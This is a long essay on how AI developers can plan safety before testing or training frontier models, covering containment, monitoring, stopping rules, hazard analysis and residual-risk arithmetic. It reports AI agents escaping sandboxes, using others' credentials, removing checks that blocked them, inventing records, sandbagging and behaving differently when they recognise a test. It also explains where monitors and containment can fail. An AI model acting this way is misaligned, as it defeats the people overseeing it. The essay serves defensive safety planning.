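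Treating a possibly Critical model as Critical is the right response to this kind of doubt. But OpenAI did so late, when work on Astra was already under way and many of the systems in use fell short of the new requirements. The company also did not describe those requirements as the Critical standard that its framework demanded before development could continue. It said that it needed a broader approach and would revise the framework to cover training and deployment together. The UK's AI Security Institute sees the same shift across the industry. It writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that practices for managing them have fallen behind.

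### A safeguard built for release: ASL-3

Anthropic had faced similar doubts about Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company responded. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a set of stricter protections in Anthropic's safety framework, required when a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

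Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. But the model clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on related tasks, and some of the outside experts who tested it said it was different in kind from any earlier model. Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution while it continued its evaluations, and kept the option of returning to the lower level. It had made this decision after launching Sonnet 3.7, before it knew whether the next model would need the protections. It also tested the new classifiers on Sonnet 3.7 through a programme that rewarded outside researchers for defeating them.

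This is how a developer should plan under uncertainty. But the measures are designed to protect a released model from misuse by customers and from theft. Anthropic does not sort them by whether they would help during a test, though readers can mostly tell from their purposes.

The main protection is a set of classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. They would have nothing to block in a test of hacking ability, and in a test of biological knowledge they would hide the ability the tester wants to measure.

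To support the classifiers, Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways past them, has specialist firms search public forums and black markets for methods already in circulation, and strengthens the classifiers within days or weeks of a discovery. None of this would stop an agent that was already breaking out of a test environment. Vetting customers would not help either when the developer itself is running the model.

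Anthropic also monitors conversations afterward, using more thorough systems than it can run in real time. These systems could show from a test's records what had happened, but too late to stop it.

The security measures would still provide much of their benefit before release, since thieves want the weights of an unreleased model at least as much as those of a released one. These measures include requiring two people to authorise certain actions and limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems. The data limit makes it slow to steal a very large file, but it would do little to stop an agent from sending a few lines of commands to an outside computer.

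### Testing without the release safeguards

Capability tests have to run without some of the protections that customers will see, because refusals would hide what a model can do. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version that hardly ever refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. METR found that the companies' safety frameworks share the aim of not underestimating a model's full capabilities.

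Safeguards that block actions also make alignment harder to study, because if one stops an agent's first improper action, the developer does not find out what the agent would have done next. OpenAI uses other AI agents as auditors. They change tasks and surroundings to provoke misconduct that would be too rare to observe, or too serious to risk, in real use. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user.

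Many tests do not require removing safeguards. A developer has to leave its classifiers on to test whether they work or how the finished product behaves. It makes sense to decide for each test which safeguards to remove and to keep the rest.

When the blocking safeguards are off, containment has to prevent harm in their place. A classifier in a released product can prevent an attack by cutting off the answer, but in a hacking test the model is supposed to attack something, so the developer must make sure that it can reach only targets built for the purpose. OpenAI continuously checks its barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape, or contact agents they should be isolated from. These checks are themselves risky because the barrier around a capable model may have a hole in it, so OpenAI's September guidelines call for a safety analysis before a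 developer uses models from frontier training runs this way.

The version of the model that rarely refuses also needs protection, because a thief or a malicious employee could do more with it than with the product. After release, Anthropic lets some users use models without classifiers restricting their output. It vets these users first, continues to monitor them, and can switch the classifiers back on. A developer can treat an unguarded test version similarly by letting few people run it and monitoring those runs more closely.

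Containment and monitoring can make up for doubtful alignment only for a limited time. In *openai shares some alignment problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns that a company that keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI answers that models will soon do most security work, including defence against other models, so protections will improve along with the capabilities they restrain. But a company that uses one model to contain another has to be able to trust the model doing the containing, which again depends on alignment. The objection to relying on containment and monitoring is weaker for a single test, because the barriers have to hold only until the test ends, and the developer can postpone the test if they look too weak for the model.

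## What should the plan contain?

Pre-test plans have no standard form, so developers have to borrow from existing guidance and methods. The guidelines that OpenAI published on 28 September 2026 are a good starting point. METR has also written template policies for companies to copy and adapt, and older industries have methods for working out what could go wrong.

### OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI asks for safety documentation before "continuing" a frontier RL run, which leaves unclear whether the document must exist when the run begins. According to 卜, the requirement applies to both starting and continuing a run. A model acts on tasks from the first day of RL, so a document finished in the second week would be too late to protect anyone during the first week.

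The guidelines have three parts, and the first covers technical safeguards. To keep a model from learning to cheat, AI agents and staff should check the training tasks and fix any that it could pass dishonestly. The Indian Express adds that graders should penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set a level of recognition that blocks the run. To test containment, they should attack their own sandboxes, the systems that host them, and every service the model could access during training, such as a stored copy of the internet. Monitoring should have high recall, meaning it catches nearly all misconduct of known kinds, even if that produces more false alarms.

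The second part covers operations. Zvi Mowshowitz lists its headings in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*: dissents, approval by senior leaders, accountability, internal transparency, audits, escalation, pausing and rollback, and whether the account of residual risk is complete. The third part covers investigating misalignment incidents, from finding the cause in training to publishing the results.

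According to 卜, OpenAI is still putting the guidelines into practice, and full safety cases remain an aspiration for the company. Mowshowitz thinks full adoption of the guidelines would leave the industry "miles ahead of where we are today" but still would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

The guidelines cover only RL training, so a company that copied them would still need to write guidelines for evaluations like the one in July. At OpenAI, the Control Room fills much of that gap by checking all research jobs that involve agents.

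### Scope and expected capability

A plan should begin by specifying which model and runs it covers, what tools the model will have, and when the coverage ends. These details matter because a test can easily fall into a gap between two policies. OpenAI's *frontier governance framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally, and in some cases internally, where the danger is that a model might get around oversight. An evaluation of a research model that nobody intends to release could fall outside both that framework and the RL guidelines.

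Suppose a developer wants to run a new model 200,000 times on programming tasks, in sandboxes without internet access. Its plan would state the model version, the number of runs, the tools in each sandbox and the number of agents working at once. The developer and all its figures, here and below, are invented.

The plan should also say what would make it out of date. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, which METR last updated in November 2025, has a useful list for this. It is a template for a company's standing policy, and it starts assessing risk when pre-training starts. After that, the developer runs lighter evaluations:

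- each time effective compute doubles (effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods);
- after each phase of post-training;
- before more teams get access to the model;
- before the model gets new tools or other abilities;
- before the model runs significant operations inside the company;
- when it shows new capabilities on benchmarks.

Most of these apply just as well to a plan for one series of tests. For example, if the invented developer gave its agents a new tool after 50,000 runs, it would be running a different test and would need to review the plan. METR wrote the template mainly to fit European and Californian rules, and does not believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels or represents the state of the art.

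The developer then has to state what it expects the model to be able to do. A vague expectation ("somewhat better at hacking than the last model") is of little use, because almost any result would fit it. METR's template gives a more definite example, a level of cyber capability at which a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A developer can predict whether its model will reach that level and later find out if it was wrong. Under the template, the plan should also cover at least one level beyond what the company's current models can do, so that the protections for the next level are already written down.

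An older template, METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, shows how to support such a prediction. The developer looks for tasks that anyone with the dangerous ability should be able to do, and checks that the model reliably fails them even after a serious effort to make it succeed. It also measures how scores on such tasks rise with computing power. It uses these results to argue how much further it can scale up the model without reaching an ability for which it has no protections. An outside organisation has to approve the argument.

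This part of the plan should also cover the number of agents. In its newer template, METR tells developers to consider a model's circumstances as well as its abilities. Those circumstances include its tools, how many copies run in parallel, how much oversight they get, and how they interact with other AI systems. Someone who tested one of the July agents alone might have judged its hacking skill fairly accurately and still badly underestimated what hundreds of them could do together.

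### Listing the hazards

AI companies mostly identify hazards by asking knowledgeable people. Their safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but describe no systematic method, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025). A workshop can produce excellent ideas, but participants can't tell whether their list of hazards is nearly complete, and the list tends to reflect what they already worry about.

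STPA, or Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a method that engineers use in aviation, rail, car-making and defence. It treats accidents as failures of control. Every part of a system may work as designed and the system may still do harm, because somebody gave the right command too late or acted on a misleading report. The analysis has four stages:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to avoid, and the hazards, which are conditions that would lead to a loss if the surroundings were unfavourable enough.
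2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, including people, teams, programs and AI agents. It shows every command and all the feedback that comes back.
3. They take each command and ask how it could cause a hazard: if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it when it does harm, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon.
4. They work out how each of these unsafe commands could come about.

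Mylius applied the method to a scenario from earlier research, in which an AI company lets an agent help with its research without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy. The agent can use the company's code and browse the web, so it could send secret code outside the company. A less capable AI model that the company trusts, a second copy of the agent, and a human auditor check the agent's work. Mylius started from 18 hazards and followed one of them, the agent sending sensitive data to outsiders, through the analysis.

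For the command to shut down the agent, the third stage gives four possibilities. The responsible team may not shut it down when data is leaking, may shut it down when nothing has happened, may wait too long, or may keep it off long after solving the problem. Other commands produce less obvious entries. The software might order a reset of the agent's memory that does not fully work. A human auditor might examine malicious work and report that it is fine. The agent might leave itself notes in ordinary files, so that even a perfect reset would achieve nothing.

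People in a workshop who ask what the model might do are more likely to think of stolen code and hidden backdoors than of a careful auditor giving the wrong answer or a team hesitating to shut the model down. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss, and these mostly lie in the connections between components. OpenAI's experience on 27 June, when nobody gave the command to stop the run, fits this pattern.

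That conclusion is rightly tentative, since the study demonstrates the method on only one scenario. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers spent five months part-time using STPA to study the reliability of the company's services. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is an encouraging result for little staff time, but an important defect is easier to recognise after it has caused an incident.

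A developer would have to adapt the analysis before using it for a test. Mylius left out everything that happens before deployment, and the example covers only the AI company's losses: stolen code, lost productivity, reputational damage and fines. A pre-test plan also needs to cover losses to outsiders, such as Hugging Face's in July.

Mowshowitz worries more generally that a safety argument based on a list of risks can leave out the one that happens. STPA reduces this problem because its analysts list the limited number of commands and connections that the developer built, rather than trying to guess every idea a model might have. But the diagram's quality depends on how well the people drawing it know their own systems. An engineer drawing OpenAI's test environment in June would probably have included the component that all the agents could reach, but might not have thought to mark it as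 a way for agents to talk to one another.

The list of hazards can then become a set of rules for the test. In STPA, analysts rewrite each hazard as a constraint that forbids it. If the hazard is that an agent contacts a machine outside its sandbox, the constraint is that agents must not do so. The invented developer treats such contact as its forbidden action.

### A limit on acceptable risk

The plan should state how much risk the developer will accept, and the developer should decide this before it knows how well the safeguards performed. Otherwise it will be tempted to call whatever risk remains acceptable. Under METR's newer template, development proceeds only if the company judges the risk acceptable. The template ties that judgement to predefined capability levels and adds a safety margin for uncertainty.

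Some critics want the limit to be zero, at least for harm to other people's systems. Mowshowitz quotes Sean Heelan, who argues that a company should run RL only if it can guarantee not to interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. Heelan thinks any difficulty in giving that guarantee is the company's problem. Mowshowitz would accept some expected interference if the company could pay for the worst possible damage and did pay for any damage it caused. He regards potentially unlimited damage as a very different situation.

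Heelan's rule is attractive because outsiders never agreed to take part in the test. But no finite amount of testing can show that a risk is zero, so a company that promised zero risk would still have to decide how much evidence was enough. Mowshowitz's version requires somebody to establish the maximum damage. That may be possible for an agent confined to machines built for the test, but it is mostly guesswork for an agent that has reached the open internet. This is a reason to judge the two situations by different standards.

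The hypothetical developer will accept an expected total of at most 0.05 unnoticed escapes across all 200,000 runs, or one for every twenty such series of tests. It also requires the chance that more than ten escape attempts succeed to be below 1 in 1,000. It sets this second limit because the average can be low even when there is a small chance of a very large disaster.

### Safeguards for the test environment

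For each hazard, the plan should name the safeguards that address it, the evidence that they work, and anything the safeguards have in common. Developers rely on alignment, containment, blocking and monitoring to different degrees at different stages, so the plan can't just copy a product's list of safeguards. Under METR's newer template, for example, a developer would identify customers before giving them access to a model's advanced hacking abilities, which doesn't help when the developer tests the model in its own data centre. The developer would also protect the weights against theft before developing a model at that level, and this does help during such a test.

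OpenAI's work after July shows how specific this part can be. Help Net Security reports that the company first paused all research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It then built a more restricted way to run code and assessed each job before letting it resume. It also cut back standing privileges (access an account keeps even when it doesn't need it), removed shared services that might have had weaknesses, and began improving its security logs.

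The company's monitors now include classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. When a classifier flags something, an automated investigator examines the agent's actions, whatever reasoning is available and the whole sequence of events. A plan should say which of these monitors will be on during the test, even if that seems too obvious to write down, because the July evaluations ran without monitors the company already had.

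The plan should list separately any component that several protections depend on. If ten thousand sandboxes depend on the same network component, a flaw in that component can open all of them. Similarly, if a monitor runs on the machines it is supposed to watch, a flaw in those machines can also disable the monitor. Removing shared services, as OpenAI did, makes it less likely that one mistake will defeat several protections at once.

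### When to pause, and when to start again

The plan should specify what will stop the runs, so that a tired person on call doesn't have to argue for stopping them from scratch. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious alerts puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. The September guidelines add that the run should pause automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time.

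A run may also have to stop even if no agent has done anything wrong. According to 卜, the guidelines call for a ready plan to pause all affected runs as soon as someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. The developer allowed the runs because it believed certain things about its systems, so the permission should end once it has reason to doubt one of them.

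METR's older template has a deadline with a similar effect. A company has four weeks from the start of its evaluations to confirm that its security matches a model's capabilities. If it cannot, it must halt frontier development until it can. Four weeks would be far too long for a pre-test plan, because the July attack took less than a week, but the same principle applies. The developer should stop when it lacks evidence of safety rather than wait for evidence of danger.

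Conditions for resuming work are harder to write than conditions for stopping it. *openai has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the condition for resuming work on a Critical model is circular, because OpenAI specifies the safeguards itself and has never published the standard they must meet. Even if an oversight committee followed the process perfectly, outsiders could not tell from that whether the safeguards were good enough. The post recommends that companies publish their criteria before they determine that a model is Critical.

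OpenAI was more concrete in August about its largest planned RL run. Help Net Security quotes the company as saying it was keeping the run on hold while smaller training runs and evaluations tested the safeguards and produced more evidence of alignment. Staff can tell from this what kind of evidence to collect, but not how much. A restart rule also needs to specify the amount, because people who are waiting to resume will otherwise tend to decide that they have enough.

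Stopping a run does not undo what the model has learned, so the guidelines call for the ability to roll the model back. ITHome reports that they also require developers to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading other models, so that they can remove its influence. Developers can do this only if they keep the necessary records from the start, so the plan for the run should include record-keeping.

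Pauses have drawbacks, and STPA treats an unnecessary or overlong shutdown as a possible unsafe command too. If staff learn that every alarm stops work for a month for no reason, they will look for ways to explain alarms away.

### Who approves the plan, and who objects

The plan should name the approvers, or at least give their positions. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the leaders with a veto include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Senior leaders in charge of a run are also responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company is supposed to consider this in their performance reviews. That gives them a personal reason to care about safety, though the same reviews presumably also consider how well the model turned out.

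Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, so that they are not all held at one level of management. METR's older template requires a third party to approve the safety case. It also calls for one specific person to have primary responsibility for carrying out the policy, and for a procedure that lets employees report violations anonymously. OpenAI has bodies that could provide a second opinion, but in November it wrote only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group. A plan should specify whether the decisions about the run in question will be reviewed.

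Before the approvers meet, the colleague who writes the dissenting report also gives an independent estimate of the risk. Mowshowitz's list describes these dissents as pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has already failed and try to explain why. This can make it easier to raise doubts about a plan that everyone else seems to like. The plan should include both the report and the training team's reply. It should also name the person who chose the dissenter, since an uncritical colleague could write a report that raises few objections.

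The procedure also depends on people feeling free to use it. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI had dismissed them the week before, and that the dismissals and how the company communicated them had left former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. The letter gives one side of an employment dispute and does not show that anyone softened a dissent report. But if it is right that colleagues are afraid, the company's formal dissents have become less informative, because readers can no longer tell whether a report is mild because the plan is sound or because its author was being cautious.

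Outsiders are less exposed to that pressure. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz describes agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases. A plan benefits from such claims because a reviewer can look for evidence that they are false.

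### Residual risk

The approvers now need to know how much risk is left with all the safeguards in place, so the invented developer has to calculate it.

The developer estimates from earlier models that an agent attempts the forbidden action in 1 of every 5,000 runs, or 40 times in 200,000 runs. The developer's monitoring misses 5 per cent of these attempts, so about two go unnoticed. Containment fails against 1 per cent of attempts. The average number of unnoticed escapes is therefore 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, which is below the limit of 0.05.

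This small figure leaves out escapes that somebody notices, and an alert may arrive only after the model has got out, as in OpenAI's September incident. Across all 40 attempts, the average number of escapes is 40 × 0.01 = 0.4. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one escape is about 33 per cent.

The assumption that containment failures are independent also needs checking, because average failure rates don't show whether it holds. An average of 1 per cent could mean that each attempt has a separate 1 per cent chance of getting through. It could also mean that there is a 1 per cent chance that all the sandboxes share a fault that lets every attempt through, and a 99 per cent chance that they have no fault.

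| | Separate failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of escapes | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average number of unnoticed escapes | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Chance of at least one escape | About 33 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Number of escapes if there are any | Usually one or two | All 40 |

If the failures are separate, a small incident is fairly likely. If they share a fault, probably nothing will get out, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 40 attempts will, about two of them unnoticed. The developer was prepared to accept only a 1 in 1,000 chance of more than ten escapes, and this is ten times that. The plan therefore meets the first limit but fails the second, which the developer could not have learned from the average.

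Monitoring and containment may also fail together. The figure of 0.02 assumes that an attempt that gets past the barrier is no harder to notice than any other, but a very capable agent might be good at both escaping and avoiding notice. In the worst case, the monitors miss every escape, and the average number of unnoticed escapes rises from 0.02 to 0.4, far above the limit. A plan that multiplies failure rates should therefore explain why the failures are unrelated.

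The developer could split the runs between environments that share as few components as possible, or run far fewer agents until it knows more. It could also stop the whole series after the first confirmed escape, to prevent a shared fault from letting all 40 agents escape. Stopping then works only if the escape attempts are spread out in time and staff notice one of the early ones.

### How many clean runs are enough?

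All these results depend on the estimate of 1 attempt in 5,000 runs, which came from earlier models. The new model may behave differently, so the developer wants to start with a pilot, a smaller set of runs under tighter restrictions. The developer needs to know how large the pilot has to be.

Statisticians have a shortcut for this called the rule of three. If an event does not occur in *n* independent runs, one can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. If the event has probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, that chance drops to 5 per cent once *n* × *p* reaches about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a pilot of *n* runs would have had less than about a 5 per cent chance of showing no events.

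A pilot of 1,000 clean runs shows only that the rate of attempts is probably below 3 in 1,000. At that rate, agents would make 600 attempts in the full series instead of 40. To support a figure of 1 in 5,000, the developer needs 3 × 5,000 = 15,000 clean runs. Because its monitors miss 5 per cent of attempts, a run that looks clean may not be, so the developer actually needs about 15,800.

A pilot of that size is also hard to complete without seeing an attempt. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 5,000, the developer should expect three attempts in 15,000 runs and would have only a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. For an 80 per cent chance of seeing none, the model would have to make an attempt only about once in 67,000 runs. The developer could still support the same figure after one attempt, but it would need about 23,700 runs in total with no second attempt.

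The other two estimates need evidence too. To support a miss rate of 5 per cent, the developer could stage 60 forbidden actions and check that the monitors caught every one. To support a containment failure rate of 1 per cent, it would need 300 attempts to break out, all unsuccessful. But this works only if failures are independent of one another. If none of the 300 attempts used a method that could expose a shared fault, the fault would go undetected, and the next agent might find it at once. A developer learns less from repeating an attack than from trying a different one, so red teams should vary their methods and attack all the services around the sandbox.

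The rule of three also assumes that the pilot resembles the full series. This assumption fails if the model behaves better because it recognises a pilot, or if agents learn from one another, as the July agents did, because one attempt can then lead to hundreds. If the runs are part of RL, the model keeps changing, so 15,000 clean runs in the first week are weak evidence about the model in the fourth. In that case, the developer would have to repeat part of the pilot at later checkpoints or rely more on safeguards that do not depend on the attempt rate.

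Even a rough estimate is useful once the main series starts. The developer expects about four attempts in the first 20,000 runs. If its monitors detect twelve, the estimate is almost certainly wrong, because the chance of seeing that many would be less than 1 in 1,000 if it were right. The plan can require a pause at twelve attempts, even if containment has stopped every one.

### Incident response and records

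The last part of the plan should define what counts as an incident and specify who responds, whom they must tell, and what evidence they will have. Mowshowitz wants OpenAI's guidelines to count a misalignment incident from the moment a model shows the intent or makes the attempt, even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. The invented developer expects 40 attempts but probably no escapes. If it counts only escapes, it may finish the series with no incidents to investigate, even though each attempt was a chance to find out why the model was testing the barrier.

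Investigating all 40 attempts in depth would be expensive, and the developer could reasonably review most of them briefly. The plan can set the level of scrutiny in advance with a table of severity levels, requiring a short review for a single blocked attempt and a full investigation for repeated or coordinated attempts. METR's newer template similarly sets reporting deadlines based on an incident's severity.

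For serious cases, OpenAI's guidelines call for experiments on the training. In an ablation, researchers remove one part of the training, such as a suspect group of tasks, to see whether the bad behaviour goes away. In resampling, they rerun the model many times from the same point to see how often it makes the same choice. Staff should get regular updates during the investigation, and they can apply to see the original transcripts and samples from the misaligned model. Affected outsiders should hear about the incident as soon as possible. The plan can help by listing contacts and authorising someone to call them before the investigation ends.

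The developer can run these experiments only if it has kept material such as earlier versions of the model, the training tasks, the grading programs and the full transcripts. According to 卜, the guidelines require a tamper-proof record of agents' interactions in all RL training, evaluations and internal deployment. The Indian Express gives the example of write-once storage, in which nobody can alter a file after saving it. This makes it harder for an agent to hide what it did and protects the record from accidental edits by staff.

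A developer should keep the original plan in the same storage as the dissent report and the reply. The hypothetical developer predicted 40 attempts, a 5 per cent miss rate and a 1 per cent containment failure rate. If it finds 300 attempts in the transcripts, it should be able to look up who made the estimate, what evidence they had and whether the dissenter had objected. It should then use the new figure to plan the next series.

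## Can a plan be sound before the system exists?

The hypothetical developer took its most important figure, one escape attempt in 5,000 runs, from earlier models because nobody had run the new one. Anyone who writes a safety plan before testing has to predict how a model will behave before anyone has observed it. Engineers who build reactors and aircraft have a similar problem, and they have a standard way of setting out their reasoning so that others can challenge it.

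### The parts of a safety case

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. In many other industries, companies showed that a product was safe by following design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to complain that a company could follow every rule without thinking hard about what might go wrong. *Safety cases for frontier AI* explains that reviewers of a safety case, by contrast, assume the system is unsafe until the company convinces them otherwise.

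The company first sets the scope: the system, its surroundings and the conditions under which the conclusion holds. It then makes a claim about the outcome, such as a limit on the risk. It supports the claim with evidence and an argument for why that evidence is enough.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* sketches a safety case for an imaginary model that anyone can use online. The claim is that the model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried. The evidence is a study of possible risks, expert opinion on which abilities would be dangerous, test results, a report from outside red-teamers, and a forecast of how much better the model might get after release. The paper offers this only as an illustration and does not claim that such a case would be good enough.

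A safety plan needs an argument linking its evidence to its claims, even when the evidence seems to need no explanation. Feakins and colleagues found a published template that skips the argument and places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Suppose a model fails all 50 tasks in a hacking test. This shows that it could not break into a hospital's network only if the hospital's defences are at least as hard to beat as the tasks, the testers got the model's best performance, and nobody gives it better tools later. The developer has to state and defend those conditions in the argument.

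Two of the five pieces of evidence in the sketch, the test results and the red-team report, require a model to test. A developer who writes a plan before testing has only the other three.

### What a developer can argue before testing

The simplest safety argument is that the model will lack the dangerous ability. In 2024, Anthropic called this probably the cleanest argument that the models of the time would not cause a catastrophe. It lets the developer ignore the model's intentions, since a model that cannot break into a computer will not do so whatever its goals. But if the model is untested, the developer has to assume that its forecast of the model's abilities is right, and that neither tools nor cooperation with other agents will make up for what one agent lacks. By August 2026, OpenAI could no longer use this argument for cybersecurity, because it could not rule out that Astra had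 Critical capability.

Another argument is that the sandbox will contain the model. This suits a plan written before testing, because the sandbox exists before the model does and engineers can attack it for weeks with the strongest models they already have. The argument implicitly assumes that the new model will be no better at escaping than those attackers were, so the developer still has to make a claim about the model's ability. But the developer only has to show that the model cannot get through this barrier, which is a narrower claim than that it is bad at hacking in general. If the machine has no physical connection to any network, even a very poor forecast of the model's ability may be good enough.

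The developer can also argue that the model will behave well. Before RL starts, the developer has little evidence for this, because RL will change the model's behaviour. It can point to similar training that turned out well, or show that it has removed the tasks on which a model could gain by cheating. By a later evaluation, it will have months of training records to examine, and the argument may be much stronger or may no longer hold. OpenAI found cheating of this kind in its training records only after the July break-in.

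Most real plans will combine the three. A developer that is unsure how its model will behave can choose a stronger barrier, and one with an imperfect barrier can test a less capable model first. In either case, the developer must still make some claim about a model nobody has run, but it can choose the claim it can best defend.

### Forecasts with a safety margin

Developers usually support claims about what a future model will be able to do by measuring earlier or smaller models and extending the trend. Because the trend may change, they add a margin. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, the margin covers a year of improvement in prompts and supporting software, plus some further training, the amount of which is measured relative to the computing power used for pre-training. Once this margin is used up, the developer has to write a new safety case.

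That margin starts from a model the developer has already tested. For an untested model, the margin may have to be much larger, because it has to cover the whole step up from the model's predecessor.

Suppose the invented developer adopts the eight-hour threshold for hacking challenges in METR's template. Its last three models reached 30 minutes, one hour and two hours on the same measure, and each had four times the effective compute of the one before. Another fourfold increase should produce a model that reaches four hours, which leaves a twofold margin below the threshold.

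Whether that is enough depends on how wrong the developer's forecasts usually are. If two thirds of its past forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the true result, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the new model has about a 4 per cent chance of crossing the eight-hour threshold. If two thirds were only within a factor of two, the chance is about 16 per cent.

To reduce that 16 per cent to 1 per cent, the developer would need a margin of about five, which means a forecast of no more than 1.6 hours. Its current model already reaches two hours, so the developer would have to put the protections for the eight-hour level in place before training anything stronger. A developer that forecasts poorly can still plan safely, but it has to put protections in place much earlier.

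The weak point in this calculation is the size of the past errors, which a company can estimate only roughly. A company that has trained three comparable models has made at most a few forecasts, and perhaps none under the conditions that matter now. It can improve the estimate only by keeping every forecast, including those that were badly wrong.

### Promises with a condition attached

A developer that cannot predict a model's abilities can still make a conditional, or if-then, commitment: if the model can do X, the developer will do Y before going further. The developer does not need to know whether the model will be able to do X, so it can make this commitment honestly before the model exists.

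Anthropic described a two-part version in 2024. For each capability threshold, the company designs evaluations meant to give a warning while a model is still some way short of it. If the model triggers no warning, the company treats this as an argument that the model does not need the stronger protections. If the model does trigger one, the company must put specified safeguards in place before deployment, which may include a full safety case.

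A pre-test plan needs conditions that apply before deployment. The invented developer could write that if a training checkpoint solves half of the two-hour challenges, nobody may run the eight-hour challenges on a machine with any network connection. The result of the easier test then determines the conditions for the harder one. This avoids much of the circularity, but someone must still choose the protections for the easier test without a result to guide them.

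The gap between warning and threshold has to be long enough for the developer to build the safeguards. If better containment takes six months to build and the model crosses the threshold four months after the warning, the developer must either stop for two months or break its promise. It should know this when it writes the promise, and it should also decide what to do when a model might cross the threshold but isn't certain to. If staff think there is a 10 per cent chance that the next training run will produce a model beyond the threshold, they can't work out whether to start from a rule that mentions only what the model "can do".

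A company can also rewrite its conditions. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's 2026 policy, describes the policy as built on flexibility and a "strong argument", notes that Anthropic can change it at any time, and concludes that readers mainly have to trust the company. It is reasonable to defend flexibility, because a rule written before a model exists may not suit the real model. But a company has the most reason to decide that a condition no longer fits when the condition is inconvenient, which is also when the condition is most useful.

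### Abilities that appear unexpectedly

Forecasts and early warnings depend on abilities growing gradually enough to follow. But abilities sometimes seem to appear suddenly, so a developer that sees near-zero scores on three models in a row may be caught off guard by a much higher score on the fourth.

Part of the surprise can come from how the developer measures progress. Suppose an attack requires 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will complete the attack in about 1 per cent of attempts (0.8²⁰). At 90 per cent per step, the success rate is 12 per cent, and at 95 per cent it is 36 per cent. A developer who records only completed attacks will see almost no success and then a sudden jump, but could forecast that jump by scoring the individual steps, where progress is steady. Developers should therefore measure the parts of a dangerous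 task as well as the whole, especially while the model still seems unable to complete it.

This helps only with tasks that somebody thought to divide into steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly because a frontier model's abilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the systems around it.

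The objection is therefore strong against a plan that relies on the model lacking certain abilities, but weaker against one that relies on containment and stopping rules, because such a plan does not require the developer to predict which new skills the model will have.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which makes both the evidence from earlier models and any early-warning evaluation less reliable. Anthropic warns that, besides sandbagging, a model could hide its inclinations by acting more harmlessly in the test than it would when its actions had consequences.

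Anthropic describes testing for deception as a recursive problem. A developer would normally test whether a model deceives people, but a deceptive model could defeat that test too. If the developer also uses the model to grade tests or monitor other models, it could interfere with that work as well. In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of how a company might argue that a very capable model was safe, and concluded that none fully dealt with this risk.

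The sketches assume some precautions a developer could take today. Staff read the records of failed tasks to check that the model was trying. Where possible, they train the model on the kind of task in the test, which makes it harder for the model to hold back. They also run the test on models of several sizes and look for a sudden drop in scores as the models get larger, since larger models should normally do better.

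This last precaution gives the developer another reason to write down a forecast. Without one, a team may treat a low score as good news and relax the protections. A team that predicted four hours and measured one would have to explain the difference. The model may be worse than expected, the test may have been faulty, or the model may have held back. The plan can require the team to keep the stronger protections until it knows the cause.

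Comparing models this way works best while the smaller ones are too weak to deceive anyone. If every model in the series deliberately underperformed, the trend would be too low from the start and the new model's score would fit it. The developer would then do better to rely on containment, where at least some of the evidence comes from inspecting the machines.

### Does writing the case distort judgement?

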